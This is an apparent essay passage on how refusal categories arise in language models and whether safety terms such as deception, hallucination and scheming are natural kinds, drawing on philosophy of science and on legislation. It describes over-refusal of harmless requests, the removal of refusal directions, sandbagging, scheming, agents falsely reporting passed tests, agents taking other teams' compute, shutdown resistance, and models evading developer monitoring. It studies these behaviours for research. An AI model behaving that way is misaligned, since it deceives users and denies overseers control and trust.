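- **A link to an existing concept of harm.** The model formed the concept in pretraining, and post-training connected it to refusal. It should make mistakes where the policy departs from ordinary ideas of harm.
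- **Surface cues.** The model reacts to words and formats that usually accompany prohibited requests. It should refuse harmless requests that contain them and answer prohibited ones that don't.

Most safety tests can't show whether a model is responding to what the policy prohibits, what is harmful, or what sounds harmful, because the prohibited requests in them are harmful and also sound harmful. Researchers need requests that have some of these properties but not others. "How do I blow up a balloon?" sounds dangerous but isn't, so a model that refuses it is probably responding to how the request sounds. A model could also use all three properties, for different parts of the policy.

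### Refusals before safety training

If models already refuse before safety training, post-training doesn't have to create refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model raised the refusal rate above 88%, and removing the direction almost eliminated refusals. The researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism.

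But those two models may not have been free of safety training. Commenters pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen's developers had used synthetic data and instructions for a closely related model. Both models also came out after ChatGPT, so they could have learned from ChatGPT refusals posted online. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) deliberately makes safety training part of pretraining, by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines to help and adding these to the data.

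The third model, Llama 1 7B, is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly, and removing its refusal direction didn't stop the refusals. Steering with that direction often produced replies that it didn't understand or couldn't help. One commenter suggested that a base model refuses because it is predicting what an "assistant" would say, and that its predictions for a "henchman" would show fewer scruples.

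Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, transferred refusal directions the other way, from base models to chat models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. They report similarly limited transfer for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues found a shared mechanism.

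The two results are compatible. Adding a direction taken from the chat model may make a base model refuse, while the chat model has acquired ways of refusing that the base model's direction doesn't affect. So post-training seems to do more than strengthen an existing mechanism, even if it builds on one.

Training on a policy category could reuse a concept of harm the model already has. Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through 39 stages of training in one open model, Olmo 3 7B. Each category's resemblance to harm in general was largely settled within the first few thousand steps. Directions from late pretraining could steer refusals in the finished model, but only modestly, while those from the earliest stages mostly produced nonsense or had no reliable effect.

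Pushing the finished model towards harmfulness made it refuse far more often, but pushing it away from harmfulness reduced refusals only slightly. We would expect this if harm were one of several inputs to refusal. The largest change in the directions came at the start of post-training, when the model's representations of privacy violations and hate speech also moved closer to that of harm in general. Training on a policy that groups these categories might have caused this, but so might the broader change in representations at the same time.

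### Training on reasons and labels

Post-training can teach different categories from the same requests, depending on how the answers are written. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. They varied only the answers to the harmful requests, using a stock refusal followed by a reason for some models and the reason alone for others.

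With the stock refusal, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% and 41% of two sets of harmless questions designed to sound harmful. Without it, the model answered 71% and 60%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, worked better than reasons about "this kind of behavior", but compliance with harmful requests was also slightly higher.

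The problem seems to come partly from repetition, not just from refusing. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless questions. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised both figures to 55%. A fixed opening may encourage a model to choose its first words from a few cues before taking the whole request into account.

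They tested this by adding the stock refusal only to training answers about one of five words. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word:

| Word paired with the stock refusal | Questions answered after training on reasons alone | Questions answered after pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

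The result for "shoot" is the clearest, because the model still answered 88% to 90% of those questions when Kim and Kim paired refusal with any other word. Only six points of the seemingly more dramatic drop for "money" are specific to that word, because the share of money questions answered fell to 42% whichever other word they chose. For "kill", the difference is three questions out of 50.

This is good evidence that models can learn cues, at least when the models are small and have little safety data. It also gives some support to reuse. A model is unlikely to learn what makes requests harmful from 256 examples, so the models trained on reasons probably drew on what they already knew about crime and injury.

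Another method, used in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), trains a model to begin each refusal with a special token for its category. One category covers questions about events too recent for the model to have information about. Suppressing a category's token during use changes the refusal rate for that category. Khindkar and Povarova report that Alagharu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with category tokens, obtained separable directions for the categories and used those directions to control refusals.

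So training can produce internal differences that correspond to a developer's categories. But a model has to distinguish the categories to write different tokens for them, and it could do this using differences in topic that it already represented. A useful control would split one category arbitrarily, for example by randomly assigning one of two tokens to each request about fraud. If the directions separated new fraud requests equally well, the test would be flawed. If they didn't, the real categories must have differed in some way the model could learn, whether in meaning or only in wording.

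### When the model reads the policy

Some models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, receive the policy with each request. The category could then exist in the model's context (the text it is currently processing), with nothing corresponding to it in the weights. The weights would supply a general ability to apply written rules, and deleting the rule would remove the category.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) checked this by deleting only the rule that a message broke, so that the message's correct label changed to "safe". Qwen3 4B changed its verdict to match in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard 8B, which its developers had trained to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

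DynaGuard flagged almost nothing when the researchers removed the whole policy. A list of rules seems to prompt it to look for violations, but it then judges what counts as a violation partly from what it learned in training. Some of the deleted rules may have overlapped with others, which would make a few of its verdicts reasonable. Still, DynaGuard's category of violation appears to depend partly on the rules in its context and partly on its weights.

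*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter measure for models that classify images. It pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times and scores zero, however good its concept of harm is.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. Those classifiers may have learned distinctions that the labellers made but the policy didn't spell out.

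Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, falls between the two. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) explains that the method trains a specification into the model, which makes it less flexible when rules change. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the aim as teaching a model to identify the relevant policies and reason about them, without having to include every policy in the prompt. The weights would then store something like the rule's text, which the model would write into its context as it reasons.

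In a related study, *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), models' written reasoning suggests that they retain a guideline's criterion after training, even when the guideline is absent. However, attacks tailored to each model still succeeded 28% to 58% of the time against the best versions, so a model can evidently state a rule without applying it reliably.

### Two copies and one boundary

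The most direct test would be to train two copies of one model on policies that differ at a single boundary. The model shouldn't be able to infer that boundary from ordinary ideas of harm or the wording of a request. A good candidate is AILuminate's rule allowing damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. Copy A could learn that rule, and copy B could learn the same rule with a limit of 50 years. Their training data would differ only in the answers to requests about people who died between 25 and 50 years ago.

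| What the copies learned | Newly worded request for a damaging falsehood about someone who died 40 years ago | Request for an accurate biography of that person | Internal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's boundary | A answers and B refuses | Both answer | A state that changes at 25 years in A and at 50 in B |
| A link to harm | Both respond alike, or B is more cautious about falsehoods in general | Both answer | The same representation of harm, perhaps with a lower threshold for refusal in B |
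| Surface cues | B refuses if the wording resembles its training examples | B sometimes refuses | Stronger responses in B to particular names, dates or phrases |

Researchers would need to train several copies of the model on each policy, because two copies trained on the same policy can differ by chance. They should also repeat the experiment with a boundary that doesn't depend on a number. A model can probably represent a cut-off in years easily, so success with this rule would be weak evidence of success with a vaguer one, such as a ban on "high-risk" advice.

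If B did learn the boundary, the next step would be to look for an untrained side effect, like the Dalmatian's uric acid. For example, B might rate falsehoods about someone who died 40 years ago as more harmful than A does, although nobody trained either copy to rate harm. That would suggest the category had begun to support inferences beyond the label.

A limited search found no exact version of this experiment, but some studies come close. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two OpenAI models that differ only in their safety training. One learned to refuse and the other learned to give the most helpful safe answer, so the training changed the whole approach rather than just one boundary.

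Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications contained the same preferences about cheese, but one attributed them to a concern for affordability and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability specification tended to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

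This shows that the text of a policy can affect what a model learns from the same examples. The specifications matched on every example and differed only in the reasons, whereas the two-policy experiment needs specifications that conflict on some examples. The researchers also reported only the models' behaviour. The same method could test a policy boundary if the specifications conflicted on one sort of request and someone compared the copies' activations on those requests.

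## Can a category be real if several mechanisms produce it?

Most training rewards a model for its outputs regardless of how it produced them, so two models can learn to give the same false report in different ways. A single model could also have several ways of doing it. Probes for lying often transfer only partly from one sort of lie to another, as we would expect if lies had several causes. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a category with several causes can still be a natural kind, mostly using pain and money as examples.

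### Pain and money

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) traces the debate to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam. Some philosophers at the time held that each type of mental state was a type of brain state. Putnam replied that, if this were true of pain, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical state whenever they felt pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. He thought this very unlikely. The alternative is that different physical states can produce, or "realize", the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

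Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science except basic physics. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people tend to spend that one and keep the other. People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, so a physical description of all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", in Fodor's phrase, a long list of unrelated things joined by "or". But economists don't need these things to have anything physical in common. If they defined a separate kind of money for each material, they would have no law about money in general.

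Fodor also expected laws about such categories to have exceptions. If one of the many physical arrangements that count as a payment doesn't have the usual effect, the law fails in that case, and a lower-level science can explain why. A few exceptions are therefore no reason to abandon the category.

### Kim's jade argument

Kim thinks multiple realizability has the opposite consequence. The two minerals that people call jade, jadeite and nephrite, have different structures. Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green and concluded that jade is green. They then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite, so "jade is green" is not well confirmed, even though every observation fits it. (Real jade can also be white or lavender, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

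If we ignored this problem, we could confirm almost anything. Every green emerald is an instance of "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", so if green emeralds confirmed that statement, they would also confirm that ravens are green. The problem arises when a category joins things that differ in ways that matter. Kim accepts that describing emeralds as "African or non-African emeralds" is harmless, because the two groups are alike in those ways.

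Kim applies this to a possible law that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If that is true of humans, it is because of how human brains are wired, so we would have no reason to expect the same of Martians with a completely different physiology. Kim concludes that if pain is multiply realized, there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, but no unified science of pain. People and reptiles would still have pains, and "pain" would still be a meaningful concept, but it wouldn't pick out a kind.

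The argument depends on which samples people have examined. If they had tested plenty of both jadeite and nephrite, they could reasonably expect the next piece of jade to be green, whichever mineral it was. So a category with two mechanisms can support predictions if the evidence covers both, or if there is some other reason to expect the mechanisms to behave alike. Researchers who study language models often don't know which mechanisms their examples cover.

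When several mechanisms produce the same behavior, a safety test can greatly overstate how well a remedy works. Suppose that one mechanism produces 60% of a model's false reports in ordinary use and a second produces the other 40%, but the first happens to produce 95% of the false reports in the developer's test. A remedy that completely disables the first mechanism and leaves the second intact will remove 95% of false reports in the test, but only 60% in ordinary use.

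### Why different mechanisms can have the same effects

*The functional unity of special science kinds* (Weiskopf 2011) gives an example of very different mechanisms that do behave alike. The eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals both use lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated cell dampens the signals from its neighbours, sharpening the edges in an image. The crab's eye does this with an almost random tangle of nerve fibres, while the mammal's uses neat layers of different cells and a different chemical messenger. Engineers have also built silicon chips that do it.

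Both animals also see Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The usual explanation is lateral inhibition, though Weiskopf notes that some researchers dispute it. If the explanation is correct, finding lateral inhibition in a newly discovered animal gives us reason to expect that it sees the bands too, even if we know nothing else about its nerves.

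Weiskopf counts a functional category as a kind if it has an important role in many successful models of how creatures do things. One such category is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm for walking, swimming or digestion. Researchers simulated the circuit that drives part of a lobster's digestion and found 452,516 different versions that produced a realistic rhythm. A biologist can explain how the lobster keeps the rhythm without knowing which version it has.

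Weiskopf accepts that, on his account, being a kind is a matter of degree. He also doubts that many generalisations hold for, say, all short-term memory stores, which range from patterns of nerve activity to electronic registers. This is a large concession, because it means a category could be indispensable for explaining how one system works but tell us little about another member of the category except what that member does.

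Other philosophers suspect that multiple realizability is an illusion that comes from describing minds coarsely and brains finely. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that the two match much better when we describe them at the same level of detail. The same problem could arise with language models. Researchers who describe behaviour as "deception" but its causes as individual SAE features are almost certain to find several mechanisms, though they may find only one if they describe the cause as "representing the truth and saying something else". Weiskopf replies that different questions require different amounts of detail. Lateral inhibition is enough to explain why an animal sees Mach bands at all, but explaining their exact width may require the details of that animal's neural circuit.

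### What keeps a functional kind together?

Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011) argues that a good model of a mental ability can divide it up in a way that doesn't match the parts of the brain. Sceptics reply that such models wrongly predict what would happen under different conditions. For example, John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognise objects uses special links that synchronise parts of the network almost instantly. Real nerve signals take time, so the model can't reliably predict what happens when they slow down.

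A defender could say that Hummel and Biederman weren't trying to explain the effects of slower signals. The sceptics worry that if researchers can dismiss any failed prediction as outside their aims, two of them could defend incompatible lists of kinds and never have to resolve their disagreement.

Many sceptics prefer Boyd's account, in which a mechanism must hold a kind's properties together but can lie outside the kind's members. People accept coins at face value because they expect others to do the same, so they spend the coins with less silver first. People's shared expectations about money may therefore be a common mechanism in Fodor's own example.

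A shared history can have a similar effect. Ruth Millikan holds that a natural kind must support many empirical generalisations. Her *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) argues that the members of many kinds in the special sciences resemble one another because they were copied from one another or from a common source. *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* applies this idea to religions, ideologies and folk wisdom. People who learn the same religion from one another share many beliefs and habits, but there is no reason to expect their brains to store them in the same way. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so their lies could resemble one another even if the models compute them differently.

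The sceptics seem right that a shared function alone doesn't justify many predictions. But evolution, copying and training can all keep an effect the same while the mechanism varies. For example, if human reviewers reward reports that sound successful, training will strengthen any process that produces such reports, whether it works by lying, by exaggerating or by failing to notice mistakes. We can then predict that false reports of success will become more common, but not which process will produce them or what else it will do.

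### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test that doesn't involve mechanisms. A pattern is real if some description of the data takes less information than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars with some random specks. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per dot. If there are few specks, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits.

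Suppose researchers have records of 1,000 episodes in which a model reported to a user, and 100 of the reports were deceptive. Writing "yes" or "no" for each episode takes 1,000 bits. But deception is rare, so a good code can use less space for the common answer. If a fraction $p$ of the episodes is deceptive, the lowest possible average cost per episode is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

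For $p = 0.1$ this is about 0.469, so the whole record takes about 469 bits.

Now suppose that all 100 deceptive reports came from the 200 episodes in which the model had an incentive to mislead. Someone who knows which episodes those were needs no further information about the other 800. Half of the 200 were deceptive, and $H(0.5)$ is 1, so the record takes 200 bits. Suppose also that 90% of the reports were deceptive in the 100 incentive episodes where the user couldn't check them, and 10% in the 100 where the user could. The record then takes 100 × 0.469 bits for each group, or about 94 bits in total.

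We also have to count the bits needed to state the categories. We assume 80 bits for the rule about incentives and another 50 for the rule about checking, both invented figures. The table leaves out the few bits needed to state the rates.

| Description | Bits for the record | Bits for the categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate only | 469 | 0 | 469 |
| Incentive or no incentive | 200 | 80 | 280 |
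| Incentive, divided by whether the user can check | 94 | 130 | 224 |
| The same 200 episodes, identified by a list | 200 | 720 | 920 |

The last row shows why an arbitrary category doesn't pass. With no rule for picking out the 200 episodes, we have to list them, and the list adds more length than the category saves. Giving the list a short name wouldn't help. Dennett points out that a general system would need a name for every possible list, so most of the names would be as long as the lists themselves.

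The broad category and the finer ones are all real by this test, because the descriptions that use them take 280 and 224 bits, both less than 469. The finer description is shorter only because there is enough data. Its rule about checking takes 50 bits to state and shortens the rest of the description by 106 bits. With a tenth as many episodes, the rule would save only about 11 bits and wouldn't be worth stating.

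Dennett makes the same point with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who use different patterns to bet on the same events. In our example, a bookmaker who knows only the overall rate might offer odds of 9 to 1 against deception in every episode. Jones knows which episodes had an incentive and bets £1 on deception in each of those 200. He wins £900 and loses £100. Brown also knows which reports the user could check, and bets £1 on each of the 100 that the user couldn't. He wins £810 and loses £10. Both make £800. Brown takes less risk, but Jones doesn't have to find out what each user could check.

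Dennett also shows that two processes can produce the same pattern. He made some of his pictures by printing sharp bars and adding specks. He made others by scattering dots more thickly in some places than in others, and then repeatedly changing small groups of dots to match their majority. He argues that even someone who can tell which process made each picture can reasonably describe both sets simply as bars.

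This is a good reply to the claim that a broad category can't be real if a more detailed one exists. But the test is easy to pass, and a pattern in old data may not continue. If the researchers wrote all 200 incentives into similar prompts, the rule may describe the wording of those prompts and fail on the next set. A real pattern is therefore a candidate for a natural kind, and researchers have to test it on new cases to find out whether it is projectible.

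### Which predictions survive?

A prediction can hold across cases with different mechanisms if it depends only on something those cases share. Deceptive reports might share the incentives that encourage them, the text the user sees or the way the user reacts.

| Prediction from one sort of deception to another | Does it survive if the mechanisms differ? |
|---|---|
| A user who believes the false report will make worse decisions | Usually, because this depends on the user and the report |
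| Deception will become more common if it pays better | Only if each mechanism responds to the reward, or training favours whatever earns it |
| Comparing the report with an independent record will expose it | Yes, if the record covers what the report is about |
| A probe trained on one sort will detect the other | Only if the mechanisms share the state that the probe reads |
| Training that removes one sort will remove the other | Only if the training changes something both mechanisms use |

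The first prediction is the safest, and it is enough to justify many rules about deception. A manager who relies on a false report about a trade loses the same amount of money whether the agent planned the lie or copied a phrase from its training data. The second prediction is less secure because Shkolnikov's coin-tossing system, which ignores rewards, would be the kind of exception Fodor expected.

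The last two predictions are about the mechanism itself, and Kim's argument is strongest for these. Weiskopf's own example supports it, since a drug that blocks chemical messengers will stop lateral inhibition in an animal's eye but not in a silicon chip. A probe or a training method could likewise fail when the mechanism changes, though it might still work if the two mechanisms share a part, such as a representation of what is true.

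Power-seeking is similar. If an agent has taken another team's computing credits, that team has lost them whatever the agent's reason. Removing the agent's permission to transfer credits will also stop further transfers whatever the reason, as long as the agent can't get round the restriction. But clearer instructions will help only if the agent was confused about its instructions, as may have happened in the shutdown experiments. They may do little for a model that has acquired a general tendency to keep itself running.

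Several ways of judging a request seem to lead to a single decision to refuse. A change to that decision should therefore have similar effects on many sorts of refusal, but a change to one of the judgements may affect only the refusals that depend on it.

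## Should safety terms be kept, split or replaced?

People who rely on an AI agent's reports and engineers who build lie detectors both talk about "deception", but the users care mainly about the damage it does and the engineers about the mechanisms that produce it. Safety researchers could keep the word, split it into narrower terms or give it up. Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts "conceptual engineering", and they disagree about how far it can succeed.

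### Who can revise a concept?

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described explication, a method for replacing one concept with another. Thomasson explains that people need it when a concept is too inexact for their purposes. Carnap's example was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales and that zoologists replaced with a narrower concept. He thought a good replacement should be exact, simple, similar to the old concept, and fruitful, in that it supports many general statements. A fruitful explication of "deception" would therefore keep most of the clear cases and allow more predictions.

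*How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger, 2020) defends a way of revising concepts that starts by asking what people want them for. Haslanger's best-known proposal defines gender by social position, because the definition is meant to help explain and fight injustice. A safety term could be used to find a fault in a model, warn users or assign blame, and the best definition may differ for each purpose.

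Cappelen is more pessimistic in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, arguing that a word's meaning depends on its history, on how experts use it and on other facts that nobody fully knows or controls. Thomasson replies that words are cultural artifacts governed by norms, which people can change. Astronomers did this in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. But they have an international body that most people defer to, which AI safety lacks. A benchmark or a statute can define a word for its own purposes, which is more realistic than changing how everyone talks.

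### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that someone who asks a question in ordinary words wants to know about the ordinary concept, so an answer about a revised concept changes the subject (discussed in McPherson and Plunkett 2024). He compared such an answer to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

This could easily happen with AI. Suppose people ask whether a company's chatbot deceives them. The company adopts Thormann's definition, which requires the chatbot to represent what its listener will believe. It finds no such representation and announces that the chatbot deceives nobody. That may be true by Thormann's definition, but users wanted to know whether they would end up believing falsehoods.

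Haslanger holds that people can improve a concept without replacing it. Physicists once defined atoms as indivisible, and kept talking about atoms after they had split one. Cappelen thinks a topic is broader than any exact definition, so a word's meaning can shift somewhat without changing the topic. Belleri (2021) argues that the objection is less serious than it looks. These replies work best when a revision serves the original question. The company's definition doesn't serve it, though it could help an engineer find out why the chatbot's answers were false.

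### Two proposals to drop a word

Griffiths wanted psychologists to drop "emotion" because he thought it covers several different kinds of state. Edouard Machery made a similar case against "concept". A person's knowledge of dogs might take the form of a prototype (a summary of typical features), exemplars (memories of particular dogs) or a theory of what makes something a dog. Machery thinks that each of these is a natural kind but that they share too little for "concept" to be one.

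Weiskopf answered that people store all three in long-term memory and can combine them into new thoughts. Machery agreed, but replied that the rules for storing and combining them probably differ. Taylor thinks this dispute has reached the same impasse as the one over emotion, because the homeostatic property cluster account is too vague to settle either. The account can still explain what natural kinds are in general, but Taylor objects that philosophers also use it as a "cookie cutter" to separate kinds from non-kinds.

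Taylor examines a model of how people combine concepts. Its background assumption is that people can combine concepts of every sort, but its detailed predictions depend on the sort. People expect a "cactus fish" to be prickly because prickliness belongs to the prototype of a cactus. They know that a pet bird is usually small and caged because they remember examples. The general category of concept helps a little with prediction, but psychologists have no agreed threshold for how much it must help to count as a natural kind. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts or emotions are natural kinds, so psychologists can't use natural-kind status to decide whether to keep the words "concept" and "emotion".

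Taylor and Vickers suggest judging a term by how much it encourages verbal disputes and other methodological problems. "Deception" does badly on this test when writers don't define it, but defining it may solve the problem.

### "Hallucination"

"Hallucination", the usual name for a model's confident falsehoods, probably has more proposed replacements than any other AI term. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* objects that the word suggests a human-like mind losing touch with reality and shifts blame from the developer to the model. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) considers alternatives such as "fact fabrication" and "stochastic parroting". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit", on the grounds that ChatGPT produces convincing text without ever trying to represent the world. That claim fits poorly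 with the evidence that models represent whether statements are true, although a model could do so and still produce text without regard to truth.

The US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges that "confabulation" also comes from psychiatry but defends it as the more neutral word. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit", arguing that the human mind is the wrong source of metaphors for a chatbot's errors.

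Others keep "hallucination" and try to define it better. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a passage which says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that has read it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries might call this a hallucination, while someone testing general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true, and a policy $P$ for resolving conflicts between sources. An output $y$ to an input $x$ is a hallucination if

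$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : \; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output, and $T_{W,P}$ classifies each claim as true, false or unknown. This would stop researchers from comparing figures that measure different things. However, the definition doesn't separate errors by cause. Read literally, it even covers a deliberate lie, although Liu and colleagues want the word to refer to errors in a model's internal picture of the world.

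Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, split the category of hallucination instead. They ask a model the same question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation".

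This split helps predict which remedies will work. Seven methods based on estimates of a model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The methods didn't use the reworded questions, so the definitions of the two categories didn't guarantee this result. Still, it isn't very surprising that errors a model sometimes avoids are easier to correct.

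The labels are less secure than the names suggest. If a model has an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten rewordings, the chance that it does so at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Kim and colleagues would count a lucky guess as accessible knowledge. Their third label, expressed uncertainty, applies if the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt under at least one condition. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A question can move from confabulation to expressed uncertainty even if the model still answers the original wording with a confident falsehood. A developer could therefore report far fewer confabulations without changing any answer that users see.

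Kim and colleagues also found that researchers can agree on a distinction without using it. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done this in their own work.

### "Scheming"

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that many experiments don't justify the word. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the prompt told models to answer wrongly if a right answer might provide dangerous information. The models did, as any model that follows instructions would. The institute's researchers think "scheming" is unwarranted when a model is only doing what it was told, and they want studies to vary how directly a prompt asks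 for the behaviour.

Defenders of the usual vocabulary accept much of the criticism of the experiments but reject the advice to avoid words like "believes" and "wants". They say that papers without these words would be harder to read and no more accurate. Strategic deception is also hard to define without them, because it involves what one agent believes and what it wants another to believe.

The Institute's researchers compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of how the actor behaves off stage. Defenders reply that the assistant is also a role, and the one users usually meet, so its apparent beliefs and desires matter for safety. Gilestro, writing about intelligence, warns of the opposite mistake, in which critics can concede that a machine has performed well but deny that the performance is evidence of anything by dismissing it as "imitation".

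The defenders seem right that avoiding all mental terms would achieve little, but the Institute's researchers accept that such terms are sometimes reasonable. They count a model as deceiving only if it represents the facts accurately. That condition is fair for research into causes, because a model that represents the facts inaccurately needs a different fix from one that deceives.

### Five options for "deception"

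| Option | When to choose it | Researcher building a detector | Evaluator writing a report | Legislator writing a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as the name of a harm | The cases do similar damage, whatever their causes | Gets a mixture of lies and honest errors | Can count how often users were misled | Needn't prove what happened inside the model |
| Split it by mechanism | A remedy works on some cases and predictably fails on others | Can test each mechanism separately | Can recommend repairs, given access to the model's activations | Risks a duty that lapses when nobody can identify the mechanism |
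| Keep the word and state its purpose each time | Several groups need the word for different reasons | Must say which cases the detector should catch | Lets readers see which results are comparable | Can define it for one law only |
| Replace it with technical terms | Researchers can measure what the new terms describe | Gets clearer labels | Gains precision, but may lose lay readers | May leave out half-truths and silence |
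| Drop it | It causes confusion that definitions can't fix | Loses little if narrower terms exist | Must list each behaviour separately | Loses a word that courts and the public already know |

The definition of deception affects a detector's score. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports 100 times that its code has passed every test. In 70 cases it represents the report as false, and in the other 30 it has lost the test results and filled in the usual answer. A detector that looks for conflicts between statements and internal representations flags 63 of the 70 and none of the 30. It has caught 90% of deceptive reports if the definition covers only the 70, but 63% if it covers all 100. The researcher should use the narrower definition, since the other 30 reports contain no such conflict.

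An evaluator should give both totals, because all 100 reports misled someone. The evaluator could call the 70 "knowing falsehoods", as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. A public warning may need a blunter word. Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023) that alerting people mattered more than settling the terminology.

Legislators have already used the term "deceptive techniques" in two laws that protect different parties. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use such techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban has other conditions, including actual or likely significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even without intent to manipulate. Freshfields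 gives the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative.

California's SB 53 covers models that deceive their developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, reportable incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, except in tests designed to elicit this. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The chatbot with the imitated voice would not meet this definition, and an agent that hid sabotage from its developer might not fall under the EU ban.

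The best general policy seems to be keeping the word "deception" and stating its purpose each time it is used. Researchers can then split it by mechanism or use technical terms in their own work, and legislators can define the harm they want to prevent. The case for dropping the word is weak because much of the confusion disappears once people say which cases they mean.

### What revision can cost

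Changing a definition makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Suppose an agent writes 100 false test reports each year, 70 of them knowingly. If an evaluator counted all 100 as "deception" last year but counts only the 70 this year, the reported rate falls by 30% with no change in the agent. Evaluators can avoid this by applying both definitions for a while and keeping the transcripts, so that others can relabel them.

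Revising a safety term can also weaken a legal obligation that depends on it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the type of incident covered by the California law as a model "deliberately evading" safeguards. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If "deceptive" came to require deliberate intent, a developer could argue that its model has no intentions and that it therefore had nothing to report. A definition based on observable events, such as a model altering the logs its developer uses to monitor it, would leave less room for this argument.

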